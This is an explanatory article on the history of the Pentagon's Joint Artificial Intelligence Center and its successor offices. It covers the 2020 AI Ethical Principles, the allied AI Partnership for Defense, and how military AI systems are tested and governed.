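# The Legacy of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in US Military AI Governance

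## The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and the offices that replaced it

The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC, pronounced "jake") was the first central office for artificial intelligence in the US Department of Defense. It opened in 2018 and closed in 2022, when the department merged it with three other offices into the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). In under four years, the center had two permanent directors and two superiors, and its purpose changed. The CDAO has since changed superiors once, and it got a new name in November 2026. The later offices took over several things from the JAIC, including a set of ethical principles for military AI, a forum with allied defense institutions, and the model of a single central AI office.

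The department, or Pentagon for short, has also used the name Department of War since September 2025. Most of its work happens in its components, which have their own command or management. These are the Army and the other military services, the combatant commands that run operations, and the defense agencies. Components start and pay for many AI projects themselves. A central AI office therefore depends heavily on organizations it does not command, and much of the JAIC's history concerns how much influence it had over them.

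### Project Maven and the founding of the JAIC

The proposal for such an office came from the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of advisers from business, universities and nonprofits that sat outside the chain of command. In October 2016 the board recommended a "centralized, focused, well-resourced organization" for applied AI research, according to *JAIC*, a commentary from GovAI, a research center on AI governance.

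The JAIC followed a much narrower effort, Project Maven. In April 2017 the deputy secretary of defense, the Pentagon's second-ranking official, set up the Maven team to bring machine learning into intelligence work. The founding memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), first assigned the team to automate part of the analysis of drone video from the campaign against the Islamic State. The team was to have people label data, buy or write computer-vision software that could detect and classify objects and alert an analyst, and then fit that software into existing military systems in 90-day sprints. Jack Shanahan, an Air Force general, directed Maven before he became the JAIC's first director. In *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*, his statement to a Senate subcommittee, Shanahan (2019) credited Maven with the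 first usable set of data, tools and infrastructure for military AI, along with templates for contracting and testing. The JAIC was to extend this work beyond intelligence to the whole department.

Deputy Secretary Patrick Shanahan (a different Shanahan) ordered the center's creation in a memo of June 27, 2018. He placed it under the department's chief information officer, Dana Deasy, who was responsible for information technology and cybersecurity. The memo, quoted in Inside Government Contracts' *Department of Defense Establishes Joint Artificial Intelligence Center* (2018), set an "overarching goal" of speeding up the delivery of AI, widening its effect across the department and synchronizing existing work. According to Military Times' *DoD stands up its artificial intelligence hub* (2018), the first projects were to start within 90 days and the center was to take over Maven. In December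 2018 Deasy told Congress that the JAIC was up and running. Maven nevertheless kept its own team, with Cameron Stanley, who now heads the JAIC's successor, as its chief from 2021 to 2022.

Later that summer, in section 238 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019 (the annual law that sets defense policy), Congress directed the Pentagon to organize its efforts to "develop, mature, and transition" AI into operational use. The secretary of defense had one year to name a senior official to coordinate that work, according to Inside Global Tech's *NDAA Renewal Addresses Uses and Implications of AI in National Security Context* (2018). President Trump signed the act on August 13, 2018, according to the American Institute of Physics. That was nearly seven weeks after the memo, so the dates do not support later accounts, which often describe the JAIC as a product of section 238. Deasy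 (2018), in *Department of Defense’s Artificial Intelligence Structure Investments and Applications*, testified more carefully that the founding of the center "dovetailed" with the law. Jack Shanahan said that his staff had used the wording of section 238 to help frame the center's roles.

### What the center could and could not do

The JAIC's best-known responsibility was to coordinate every AI project in the department that cost more than $15 million a year. Smaller projects stayed with the service or agency that ran them. Breaking Defense's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Created Under DoD CIO* (2018) described this as oversight of almost all the AI efforts of the services and agencies. Deasy and Jack Shanahan both described a more limited role to Congress. The JAIC would begin getting the larger projects to use common tools and software libraries, follow agreed practices for handling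 data and submit to rigorous testing, but it would not control how a component carried out its project or the money for it. A greater role in the components' programs would come "over time, when properly resourced".

The center's projects fell into two groups. A *national mission initiative* dealt with a pressing problem that several services shared and that called for both new technology and new ways of operating. The JAIC normally led these, with teams of its own staff and specialists on rotation from elsewhere in the department. A *component mission initiative* dealt with a problem inside one component, which ran the project while the JAIC helped with funding, tools and advice.

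Predictive maintenance, one of the first national mission initiatives, aimed to forecast which parts of a machine would fail so that crews could repair them beforehand and keep more aircraft available at lower cost. The JAIC began with the H-60 helicopters of the Army and its special operations forces. Shanahan said the center chose them because there was enough data to train algorithms, it could define what counted as a return on the investment, and the secretary of defense had already told the services to improve their readiness rates. Other aircraft and vehicles were to follow. Early initiatives also covered disaster relief, defense of the department's networks, and the analysis of surveillance imagery, which included Maven's work.

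Each project was also meant to leave behind data, software and standards that the next team could reuse. Deasy and Shanahan called this the common foundation and tied it to the department's move to cloud computing, which was also part of Deasy's job. The JAIC was to concentrate on technology that was nearly ready for use, while the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering handled basic research and longer-term development. That office now supervises the JAIC's successor.

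### "JAIC 2.0" and the move to the deputy secretary

In late 2020 the center's new director, Lieutenant General Michael Groen, announced a change of direction called "JAIC 2.0". Until then the JAIC had mainly built products. It started with low-stakes ones, such as a computer-vision tool for tracking wildfires that the National Guard later put into operation, and went on to products for the battlefield. FedScoop's *‘JAIC 2.0’ moves away from building products* reports that under Groen's plan the center would still make some products but would mainly help the rest of the department become ready for AI.

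In practice, this meant providing services that other offices could use. One was the Joint Common Foundation, a platform meant to let any unit work with the department's data and write AI software. Another was a set of ready-made contracting arrangements for AI, which was difficult to buy under the Pentagon's ordinary purchasing rules, partly because machine-learning systems keep changing after purchase. Groen's team also tried to connect organizations within the department that often did not work well together.

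Congress strengthened the center's position almost at once through the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021, which became law on January 1, 2021. Section 232 amended the older section 238 to cover AI acquisition as well. It also called for regulations to ensure that the JAIC's director could find, use and share data and AI models from across the department. Other provisions let the director buy up to $75 million of AI a year, according to LexBlog, and created a board of outside advisers for the center.

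The same section changed the director's superior, though published accounts disagree on when. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) dates the move from the chief information officer to the deputy secretary to a December 2021 memo. The U.S. Congress' *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title II, Subtitle C* (2021) puts the change earlier, stating that the JAIC's director "shall report directly to the Deputy Secretary of Defense without intervening authority" for two years from enactment. The deputy secretary could extend the arrangement by notifying Congress. Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2021* also describes the section as replacing the chief information officer with the deputy secretary as the director's superior.

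The December 2021 memo fits that reading. In the passage that the Congressional Research Service quotes, the new office reports to the deputy secretary "pursuant to Section 238", as Congress had amended it eleven months earlier. So the central AI office was under the chief information officer from June 2018 until the end of 2020, and under the deputy secretary from January 1, 2021. The memo kept that reporting line for a larger organization. Congress had allowed for such a change by defining the JAIC in the act to include "any successor".

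### Four offices become the CDAO

Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks signed the memo on December 8, 2021. It created a Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, with a supporting office; the abbreviation CDAO serves for both. The Pentagon's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, lists the four organizations that went into the CDAO in the DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office’s* (2024) governance of AI:

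- the JAIC;
- the Defense Digital Service, a team for digital projects;
- the office of the Chief Data Officer, who was responsible for making common, usable data available across the department;
- the office behind Advana, a data and analytics platform that had begun as a tool for the Pentagon's comptroller.

DefenseScoop, a news site that covers defense technology, adds Maven to the list. The CDAO's own history, like the Inspector General's, has four.

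The merger was loose at first. Hicks placed the new officer between the Defense Digital Service and the department's top leadership. The Chief Data Officer was to work with the CDAO but still report through the chief information officer, as an earlier law required. The CDAO declared itself ready for initial operations on February 1, 2022, and the JAIC ceased to exist as a separate body that year.

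On the same day, Hicks set out the CDAO's duties. It would lead the department's strategy and policy for data, analytics and AI, and remove institutional obstacles to their use. It would build digital infrastructure on which components could develop and run their own systems. It would also identify proven solutions and expand their use, and send digital specialists to help in a crisis. This assignment was broader than the JAIC's original one because it covered data and digital services as well as AI, and it gave the CDAO the lead on policy. Building AI from scratch was no longer prominent. A second memo clarified how the new officer's role differed from those of other senior officials.

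Hicks wanted a permanent charter by June 1, 2022, but the Inspector General found it still in draft two years later. A charter now exists, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, cites it in its October 2026 report *Artificial Intelligence* as the directive that gives the CDAO primary policy oversight of how the department develops and deploys AI. The department's components still do most of the work. The CDAO's remit also includes Responsible AI, the Pentagon's name for its approach to putting the AI Ethical Principles of February 2020 into practice.

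### Under Research and Engineering, and under a new name

On August 14, 2025, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved the CDAO under the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, effective immediately, the office announced (CDAO, 2025). Feinberg's stated purpose was to deliver systems faster by putting AI strategy, development and use under one official, in line with the White House's AI Action Plan. The CDAO kept the duties that Congress had assigned to it, but it was now further from the top of the department, with its head reporting to an under secretary, Emil Michael, who is also the department's chief technology officer. Secretary Pete Hegseth later announced a wider overhaul that put Michael in charge of a group of technology organizations, including the CDAO, the research agency DARPA and the Defense Innovation Unit, which works with commercial companies.

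Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 gave the CDAO seven "pace-setting projects" to lead. The most widely used is GenAI.mil, which offers generative AI tools to the department's military, civilian and contract staff. CDAO's *Organization* reports one million users and nearly 40 million prompts. Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) describes two of the other projects, Swarm Forge, which develops new drone capabilities with US Special Operations Command, and Agent Network, which puts AI agents into command-and-control systems. The office also runs two large platforms that began before the strategy. The War Data Platform is the restructured Advana. The Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, combines intelligence and battlefield information for commanders. Pentagon leaders have directed that Maven become a program of record, an acquisition program with its own approved budget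 line.

On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their official language. The Pentagon then made the most recent change to the CDAO, renaming it the Super Intelligence Office on November 13. Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) takes that date from the department's release. The order defines the new term as covering the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). Programs, solicitations and partnerships continue as before, and the laws and directives that govern the office's work still use the term "artificial intelligence."

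Cameron Stanley leads the renamed office, with Andrew Mapes as principal deputy. Stanley ran Maven, then served as chief data officer for the Pentagon's intelligence under secretary, and joined the office from Amazon Web Services. The rest of the leadership is less clear. In September 2026 CDAO's *Leadership* page still named deputies for warfighting, intelligence, business systems and policy, and program directors for Maven and the War Data Platform. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that by late November the office's redesigned website listed only Stanley and Mapes. An anonymous source told Vincent that Maven's program director, Colonel Molly Solsbury, had left that post and that several other senior positions were empty. Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who held those positions.

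| Dates | Office | Superior | Main task |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 to December 2020 | JAIC | Chief Information Officer | Build and deliver AI products; coordinate projects above $15 million a year; from late 2020, help the whole department adopt AI |
| January 2021 to January 2022 | JAIC | Deputy Secretary of Defense | Help components adopt AI through shared platforms and contracts |
| February 2022 to August 2025 | CDAO | Deputy Secretary of Defense | Lead strategy and policy for data, analytics and AI; build shared infrastructure; expand proven systems |
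| August 2025 to November 2026 | CDAO | Under Secretary for Research and Engineering | Same legal duties; from January 2026, lead the pace-setting projects |
| Since November 13, 2026 | Super Intelligence Office (the renamed CDAO) | Under Secretary for Research and Engineering | Existing programs continue |

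## The ethical principles and the forum with allies

The AI Ethical Principles came from the Defense Innovation Board, not the JAIC. The board, an outside panel, had proposed a central AI office in 2016. The secretary of defense asked it for recommendations in 2018, and it published them on October 31, 2019, after 15 months of private deliberation and public meetings (Klare, 2019, *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*).

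The board held two public listening sessions at universities and three roundtables with AI researchers, retired generals, human rights lawyers, arms control activists and others. More than 100 experts contributed, and the public submitted almost 200 pages of comments, according to the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles*. The board also tested its draft on policy scenarios and in a classified session on how the military might use AI in war. Officials from close partner nations sat on a Pentagon working group that helped with this work, so some allies contributed to the principles before the JAIC had a forum for discussing them.

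Secretary of Defense Mark Esper adopted five ethical principles on February 21, 2020. They apply to all of the department's AI, in combat and in office work. The department kept the board's five headings but edited the text under each.

| Principle | What it asks for | What the department changed in the board's wording |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | People use appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI | Added "care"; dropped responsibility for "outcomes" |
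| Equitable | The department takes deliberate steps to reduce unintended bias | "Avoid" became "minimize"; dropped the mention of harm to persons |
| Traceable | The people involved understand the technology and how developers built it, and can audit its methods and data sources | "Technical experts" became "relevant personnel" |
| Reliable | Each system has clearly defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness in those uses throughout its life | "Robustness" became "effectiveness" |
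| Governable | The system does its intended job, can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and has an off switch in case it behaves in unintended ways | Dropped "human or automated" shutdown and the word "escalatory" |

The edits broadened "traceable", since engineers may no longer be the only people who need to understand the system; an operator or a program manager may need to as well. They narrowed "responsible" by making people answer for developing, deploying and using an AI system, where the board's text would have made them answer for what it ended up doing. Neither version forbids any use of AI. The board wrote that it did not intend the principles to "restrict the Department's capabilities", and a separate, older directive governs autonomy in weapons.

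### What "governable" would require

Gen. Jack Shanahan, then the JAIC's director, said of the fifth principle that "there has to be a way to disengage or deactivate" a system that shows unintended behavior (Alva Review-Courier, *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war*, 2020).

If a unit uses software like Maven's to spot vehicles in drone video, its developers would first have to write down what the software is for, such as finding trucks in daylight desert footage. Otherwise nobody can tell which behavior is unintended. Someone then has to monitor how it performs in the field, for instance by counting how often analysts reject its alerts, to quickly catch a surge of false alarms after a move to snowy terrain. Finally, a person on shift needs the means and the authority to turn off the alerts while the video keeps running. Turning them off only helps if the unit still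 has enough analysts to watch the video by eye, and hasn't let them go because the software was doing that work.

This is an easy case because the software cannot act without a human. A system that shoots down incoming missiles may have only seconds to act, and an operator may notice a mistake too late. The board's phrase "human or automated" covered such cases by allowing a second mechanism to shut the system down without waiting for a person. The adopted wording still permits an automatic cutoff but no longer mentions one. It also doesn't set a response time or specify who controls the shutdown. The people who write each system's requirements and test it make those decisions.

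### The JAIC's ethics staff and the May 2021 memo

The department made the JAIC its focal point for coordinating implementation, according to JAIC's *A Closer Look*. The board had wanted the center to have a broader role. In its twelve recommendations, it asked the JAIC to sort the Pentagon's uses of AI by ethical, safety and legal risk, so that low-risk projects could move fast and others would get closer scrutiny. It also asked the JAIC to assess whether the department was applying the principles properly, as part of the oversight that section 238 required.

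The center's small ethics staff, under Alka Patel, began in March 2020 by setting up a subcommittee of about 50 people from all the major components, which met monthly. It wrote a model card, a standard form that documents a trained model, and tried it on Project Salus, the JAIC's tool for forecasting supply shortages during the COVID-19 pandemic. It also worked on putting the principles into the documents the JAIC used to invite bids from companies. JAIC's *The AI Ethics Journey Will Hit New Heights in 2021* lists further tools, such as a harms analysis, as in development at the end of that first year.

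The best-known of these efforts was the Responsible AI Champions pilot. Fifteen JAIC employees from different parts of the center spent nine weeks on case studies and discussions of how the principles applied to their own jobs, and were then to teach their colleagues. The JAIC declared the pilot a success based on participants' feedback, which is thin evidence, and fifteen people from a single office is a small start for a department of about three million. Patel planned a second pilot for the rest of the department in spring 2021 and said that "understanding has to occur across the Department before we can put out policy".

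Department-wide orders followed on May 26, 2021, in a memo from Deputy Secretary Hicks. The memo, Department of Defense (2021), reaffirmed the five principles and added six "foundational tenets". The principles describe what AI systems and the people who use them should be like. The tenets concern the organization around them:

- **Governance:** each component, and the department as a whole, has clear rules for oversight and accountability.
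- **Warfighter trust:** troops get training, and testing draws on real-time monitoring, measures of an algorithm's confidence and feedback from users.
- **Product and acquisition lifecycle:** program teams have tools and guidance for managing risk from purchase through service.
- **Requirements validation:** Responsible AI is part of the formal requirements for new systems.
- **Responsible AI ecosystem:** the department works with universities, industry and allies, and promotes international norms.
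- **Workforce:** the department recruits, trains and keeps people who understand Responsible AI.

Hicks put the JAIC's director in charge of coordinating this work through a new Responsible AI Working Council. More than a dozen offices each had 14 days to name a representative at the rank of colonel or its civilian equivalent, and the JAIC was to train these representatives with material from the Champions pilot. The council had 150 days, until October 23, 2021, to finish a plan, which appeared in 2022 as the Pathway.

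### A different use of "Responsible AI"

Hegseth's strategy memo of January 9, 2026 (Department of War, 2026) has one paragraph on Responsible AI, under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The term there covers what the department will accept from the companies that sell it models, rather than how the department itself builds, tests and controls AI, as it did in the 2021 memo.

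The paragraph rules out models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers and models with usage policies "that may limit lawful military applications". Hegseth gave the CDAO 90 days, until April 9, to create benchmarks for model objectivity and make them a primary criterion for buying models. The Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment had 180 days, until July 8, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The memo also required the CDAO to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with it, but set no deadline.

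Hegseth justifies the first rule by saying that "social ideology" has no place in the department and can distort a model's answers. The rest of the memo presents military AI as a race in which delay is the greater danger. A further, nonpolitical argument for the ban on vendor limits is that the law, rather than a supplier's terms of service, should determine what the armed forces may do, especially when a commander discovers those terms during an operation.

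Critics object to what the paragraph leaves out. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* argues that "any lawful use" holds AI only to the legal standard for any use of force, although the department had favored a stricter standard for human control of autonomous weapons. Hegseth did not withdraw that preference, so commanders may interpret it differently or ignore it. In *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026), Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology rejects the idea that responsibility competes with military strength. He says responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI" because good testing shows operators what a system can and cannot do.

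The two sides are partly talking about different things. The department can buy a model with no vendor limits and still test it, document it and keep the ability to shut it off. But legality is a lower standard than the 2020 principles, since a lawful system can still be biased, untraceable or unreliable outside the conditions in which it was tested. The most likely direct conflict is over the "equitable" principle. A company that adjusts a language model to reduce unintended bias is following that principle, but a buyer could see the same adjustment as ideological tuning. Much would depend on how the objectivity benchmarks distinguish the two.

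### Whether the 2020 principles still apply

Hegseth's memo neither mentions the AI Ethical Principles nor rescinds them. In October 2026 the GAO still defined Responsible AI as the approach that implements them, and treated the new paragraph as a clarification of that approach. The principles therefore remain formally in place, but it is unclear how much they affect practice. They are also vulnerable because they rest on a secretary's memo, which any later secretary can replace, and because the order to realign existing guidance lets the CDAO rewrite the documents that implement them.

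Implementation of the 2026 paragraph is only partly visible. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Pentagon's top contracting policy official sent acquisition leaders guidance on buying AI in line with President Trump's directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The guidance covered the same theme as the objectivity benchmarks, six months after their deadline, but it came from the contracting office, whereas the CDAO was responsible for the benchmarks. It is not clear whether the "any lawful use" clause became standard by July 8.

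The department did insist on the substance of that clause with Anthropic, whose models were then deeply embedded in military systems. Anthropic wanted contract terms against using its models for mass surveillance of US citizens or for fully autonomous lethal weapons. Neither limit came from the 2020 principles, which do not rule out any category of use. The department demanded that the models be available for "all lawful purposes". Talks broke down after the Pentagon issued an ultimatum in February 2026 (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*), and the department designated the company a supply chain risk. By September it had moved about 90% of its classified work to other companies' models, Under Secretary Emil Michael said (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Later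 that month an appeals court upheld the blacklisting (Federal Times, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that the court's broad reading of a supply chain law could make contractors warier of airing disputes with the department.

### The AI Partnership for Defense

The JAIC created the forum with allies, though not the ethical principles. Delegations from 13 nations met online on September 15 and 16, 2020: the United States, Australia, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, France, Israel, Japan, Norway, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. The JAIC reported that they discussed ethical principles and how to build them into the development of AI. About 100 officials took part, some 80 of them from abroad.

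Mark Beall, the JAIC's head of strategy and policy, hoped policy talks would lead to technical cooperation. Beall's personal goal was a framework for sharing data and working together on "very powerful, detailed algorithms", according to Breaking Defense's *13 nations meet on ethics for military AI* (2020). Beall also wanted three meetings a year and more members from among the 40 to 50 friendly nations the center had contacted.

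Germany, the Netherlands and Singapore joined the forum in May 2021, according to JAIC's *DoD Joint AI Center Facilitates Third International AI Dialogue for Defense*. That brought the membership to 16, and it was still 16 four years later. The UK became the first country outside the US to host the forum, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK MOD host international AI Defence partnership forum*, and Canada and Norway followed.

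| Meeting | Date | Host | Main topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | September 2020 | JAIC | Ethical principles |
| Second | January 2021 | JAIC | Getting data ready for AI |
| Third | May 2021 | JAIC | Workforce |
| Fourth | October 2021 | UK | Governance |
| Fifth | March 2022 | Canada | Partnerships with industry and universities |
| Seventh | June 2023 | CDAO and Norway | Data quality |
| Ninth | April 2024 | CDAO | Acquisition and partnerships |
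| Tenth | October 2024 | CDAO | Putting Responsible AI into practice |
| Eleventh | June 2025 | CDAO | Use cases |

The forum met four times in its first 14 months, then just under twice a year. The tenth meeting, in Reston, Virginia, was the first held in person, and members worked through tabletop exercises on Responsible AI, according to CDAO's *In-Person PfD on RAI Ignites Engagement* (2024). The CDAO (2025) reported that at the eleventh meeting, on June 25, 2025, members presented examples of AI in use and the difficulties they had met.

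There is no sign of a twelfth meeting. The June 2025 meeting was still the newest entry on the CDAO blog that December, and CDAO's *Newsroom* listed no later one in September 2026. This is weak evidence, since the office may meet allies without announcing it. The release on the CDAO's new name, which appears in Soldier Systems' *Archive for the ‘AI / ML’ Category*, promised that "defense partnerships" would continue but did not name this forum.

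The forum has mainly produced discussion. At the fourth meeting, members compared how they govern AI, and Groen, then the JAIC's director, called it "exceedingly fruitful" to hear other countries' methods and adapt them (JAIC, *DoD Joint AI Center participates in the fourth International AI Dialogue*). The fifth included exercises on working with industry, according to JAIC's *DoD Joint AI Center Holds fifth International Dialogue for AI in Defense* (2022). For the seventh, the CDAO lists case studies and roundtables on labeling data and judging its quality, and it credits the Partnership with building a community of specialists. None of the official accounts reports an agreement to share data, a common testing standard or a jointly built algorithm, which is what Beall had hoped for. The discussions are confidential, so they may have had effects that outsiders cannot see.

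Trabucco (2020), in *AI Partnership for Defense is a Step in the Right Direction*, supported the forum but raised three problems early on. Members have different legal obligations, and European data rules in particular could hinder data sharing. Germany and the Netherlands were not members. The members had also agreed on values without a strategy for what to do together. The JAIC brought in the two missing countries within eight months. The other two problems are harder for such a forum to solve, because defense officials who meet to exchange good practices cannot change their countries' laws or bind their governments.

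### NATO's principles and the Political Declaration

The evidence that the Partnership contributed to the international agreements that followed is weak. NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in October 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The list includes all five of the Pentagon's ideas, with "governability" repeated almost word for word. This resemblance is good evidence that the American principles had influence, but they may not have reached NATO through the Partnership. Nine of the Partnership's 16 members belonged to NATO at the time, but the alliance had 30 members, and the United States, as one of them, could propose its wording in NATO's own committees.

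In February 2023, at a summit in The Hague, the US launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding set of commitments. Policy officials at the State Department and the Pentagon led the work. When representatives of 60 countries met near Washington in March 2024 to discuss carrying it out, the agenda drew heavily on the principles that Esper adopted in 2020 and on the CDAO's online Responsible AI Toolkit, according to Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push*. The Declaration also repeats wording from those principles when it calls for "explicit, well-defined uses", "transparent and auditable" documentation and safeguards against "unintended behavior". The first two phrases go back to the Defense Innovation Board.

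The CDAO supplied expertise. Matthew Kuan Johnson, the toolkit's chief architect, took delegates through it and answered their questions. The countries then formed three working groups, with the US and Bahrain leading the one on assurance, Canada and Portugal the one on accountability, and Austria the one on oversight. By October 2024, almost 60 nations had endorsed the Declaration, according to DefenseScoop's *Nearly 60 militaries now endorse U.S.-launched pledge on ‘responsible AI’*. Although Israel was a founding member of the Partnership, it was among the later nations to sign the Declaration.

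The US position on such commitments in 2026 is less certain. Hegseth's strategy mentions allies and partners mainly as a source of access, capabilities, investment and insight, and refers to neither the Declaration nor the Partnership. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, had agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). That is close to the "responsible" principle, but it is an understanding between two leaders, and Beall had not expected China to join the Partnership any time soon. It also doesn't show whether the US still backs the Declaration it launched.

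## Staff, oversight and testing under the principles

The "reliable" principle commits the Pentagon to testing each AI system throughout its life, which requires testers, methods and money. At the JAIC, a Test, Evaluation and Assessment team under Jane Pinelis did this work. She had previously run testing for Project Maven, according to AIAA's *Yevgeniya “Jane” Pinelis*, and came to lead testing and Responsible AI work on the center's own products.

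In May 2020 the JAIC described three kinds of testing for every product. Algorithm testing measures a model by itself, for example by counting how many trucks it finds in a set of labeled images. System testing checks that the model works with the hardware and software around it. In operational testing, troops use the whole system in realistic conditions. An accurate truck detector can still fail operational testing if its alerts reach the analyst after the truck has left.

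To test algorithms, the team bought a *test harness*, software that runs a model on test data and scores it. The first one, for the JAIC's logistics initiative, ran vendors' models on data that resembled the real task, and the team used the scores to advise on fielding the models. The JAIC planned to open the harness to testers across the department.

Ethics was harder to test than accuracy. ExecutiveGov quotes Pinelis as saying that ethical requirements are "very qualitative" and that testers have to translate them into something they can quantify. A tester can measure whether a model makes more mistakes about one group of people than another, but this does not determine how large a gap is acceptable. A later fact sheet, CDAO's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Test & Evaluation* (2022), says that programs should not expect "magic" numbers for Responsible AI. They would have to build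 an *assurance case*, which uses several kinds of evidence to argue that they had reduced the risks.

Pinelis's team also worked on testing standards and procedures, and some of that work probably survives in the CDAO's testing frameworks, which help testers without AI expertise draft a test plan. Elliott's *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities* (2022) dates the first concrete frameworks to about 2020, when the JAIC was doing this work, but does not credit them to a particular office. The framework for operational testing favors small, frequent tests that build up to the formal one. It also calls for systems that fail gracefully, because nobody can test every situation. Another framework addresses the risk that operators will trust a system too much or too little. The CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) shows that by February 2024 the guidance covered the model, its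 integration into a larger system, the people using it and operational testing.

The CDAO inherited its contract for testing services from the JAIC. In February 2021 the JAIC invited companies to offer such services under a ceiling of more than $249 million, according to Nextgov's *JAIC Seeks Test and Evaluation Services for Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Pinelis hoped that a ready-made contract would help new technology cross the "valley of death" between a prototype and a system in service. A year later the JAIC announced agreements with 79 companies, each worth up to $15 million. Any federal agency can use the arrangement, and CDAO's *Test and Evaluation Services* gives an expected ordering time of less than 90 days.

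Pinelis also moved to the CDAO, as chief of AI assurance. Elliott lists two test harnesses that her new office used, one from the company MORSE Corp and one from Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory. The office also used two tools from DARPA programs, one to measure how well a model withstands deliberate deception and one to show which parts of an image influenced the model's answer.

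The research and engineering office, which did not yet supervise the CDAO, also published guidance, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), for testing during development. Two months later, in April 2025, Jack Shanahan said the Pentagon "is not well postured yet" to test AI and other software that needs continuous updating, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. He still thought nobody in the world tested better than the US military services.

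### The Pathway and the toolkits

Hicks signed the Pathway in June 2022. It divided the six tenets of her 2021 memo into 64 lines of effort and assigned each to one or more offices. According to GAO, the CDAO was to provide policy and guidance, while the components carried out much of the work and found the people and resources for it. One of the first tasks they completed was naming a Responsible AI lead in each component.

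Another early task was an inventory of the department's AI. CDAO's *RAI Chief Diane Staheli* describes staff collecting data for it in late 2022. As of February 2026, the CDAO had counted 378 uses of AI, but its officials told GAO that the real total was probably higher.

The CDAO released the Responsible AI Toolkit, the centerpiece of the Pathway, on November 14, 2023, according to Akin Gump's *Department of Defense Releases AI Toolkit* (2023). The toolkit is a website that guides a project team through the SHIELD assessment, a series of questions covering a project from the first idea to daily use. A team can filter the questions by role, so a program manager can skip those meant for a data scientist or a lawyer. The site also links to more than 70 tools, most of them open source.

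The CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* lists guidelines from the Defense Innovation Unit, a risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and an engineering standard for ethical design as the toolkit's main sources. The JAIC's contribution is harder to trace, but its ethics staff had worked on model cards and a harms analysis, and the CDAO planned to add templates for both to the toolkit.

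### One system in the toolkit

In *Responsible AI*, Robinson and Hanna (2023) gave contractors at a November 2023 workshop a practice case about bidding to build "automatic recognition of hostile forces in active warzones". They supplied no model answers, but a team might use the toolkit's questions to work through the case. For example, the system might have to find enemy armored vehicles in drone video.

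At intake, the team describes the intended use and how it relates to existing systems. It then translates the need into requirements, in three steps that the CDAO sets out. For example, the operational requirement might be to warn analysts of armored vehicles by day and night, in dust and in towns. The functional requirement would be for the software to mark such vehicles in live video. The technical requirement would set numerical limits, such as a minimum detection rate, a maximum false-alarm rate and a maximum delay.

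Next the team writes *statements of concern*, which can be as short as a sentence or two, and estimates how likely and how serious each concern is. For example, the team might be concerned that the software will mark civilian trucks as hostile. The team proposes a remedy, such as requiring an analyst to confirm every detection, and a way to measure whether it works. CDAO's *examples of statements of concern* include the risk that users will adapt a system to new purposes. CDAO suggests designating people to monitor how others use the system and assess each adaptation for risk.

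Before development starts, the team decides which errors matter most. With a high confidence threshold for reporting vehicles, the software will miss more tanks, while a lower one will cause it to report more civilian trucks as targets. The CDAO also has the team check its data. Footage from a desert exercise may not represent a city at war, and the people who labeled it may not have known what was on the ground. The team must also plan how to stop the system or return to an earlier version, and ask whether AI suits the task.

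During development or purchase, the team builds in a way to monitor the system. Testers then check how well it handles altered images, changing data, human error and deliberate attacks, such as enemy crews covering their vehicles with patterns meant to cause errors, according to the CDAO. Before deployment, the unit tries the system on the hardware it will use in the field, trains its operators and sets up a way to report incidents. Monitoring continues after deployment, and the CDAO extends it to the operators because analysts who rely on the software may lose the skill to work without it.

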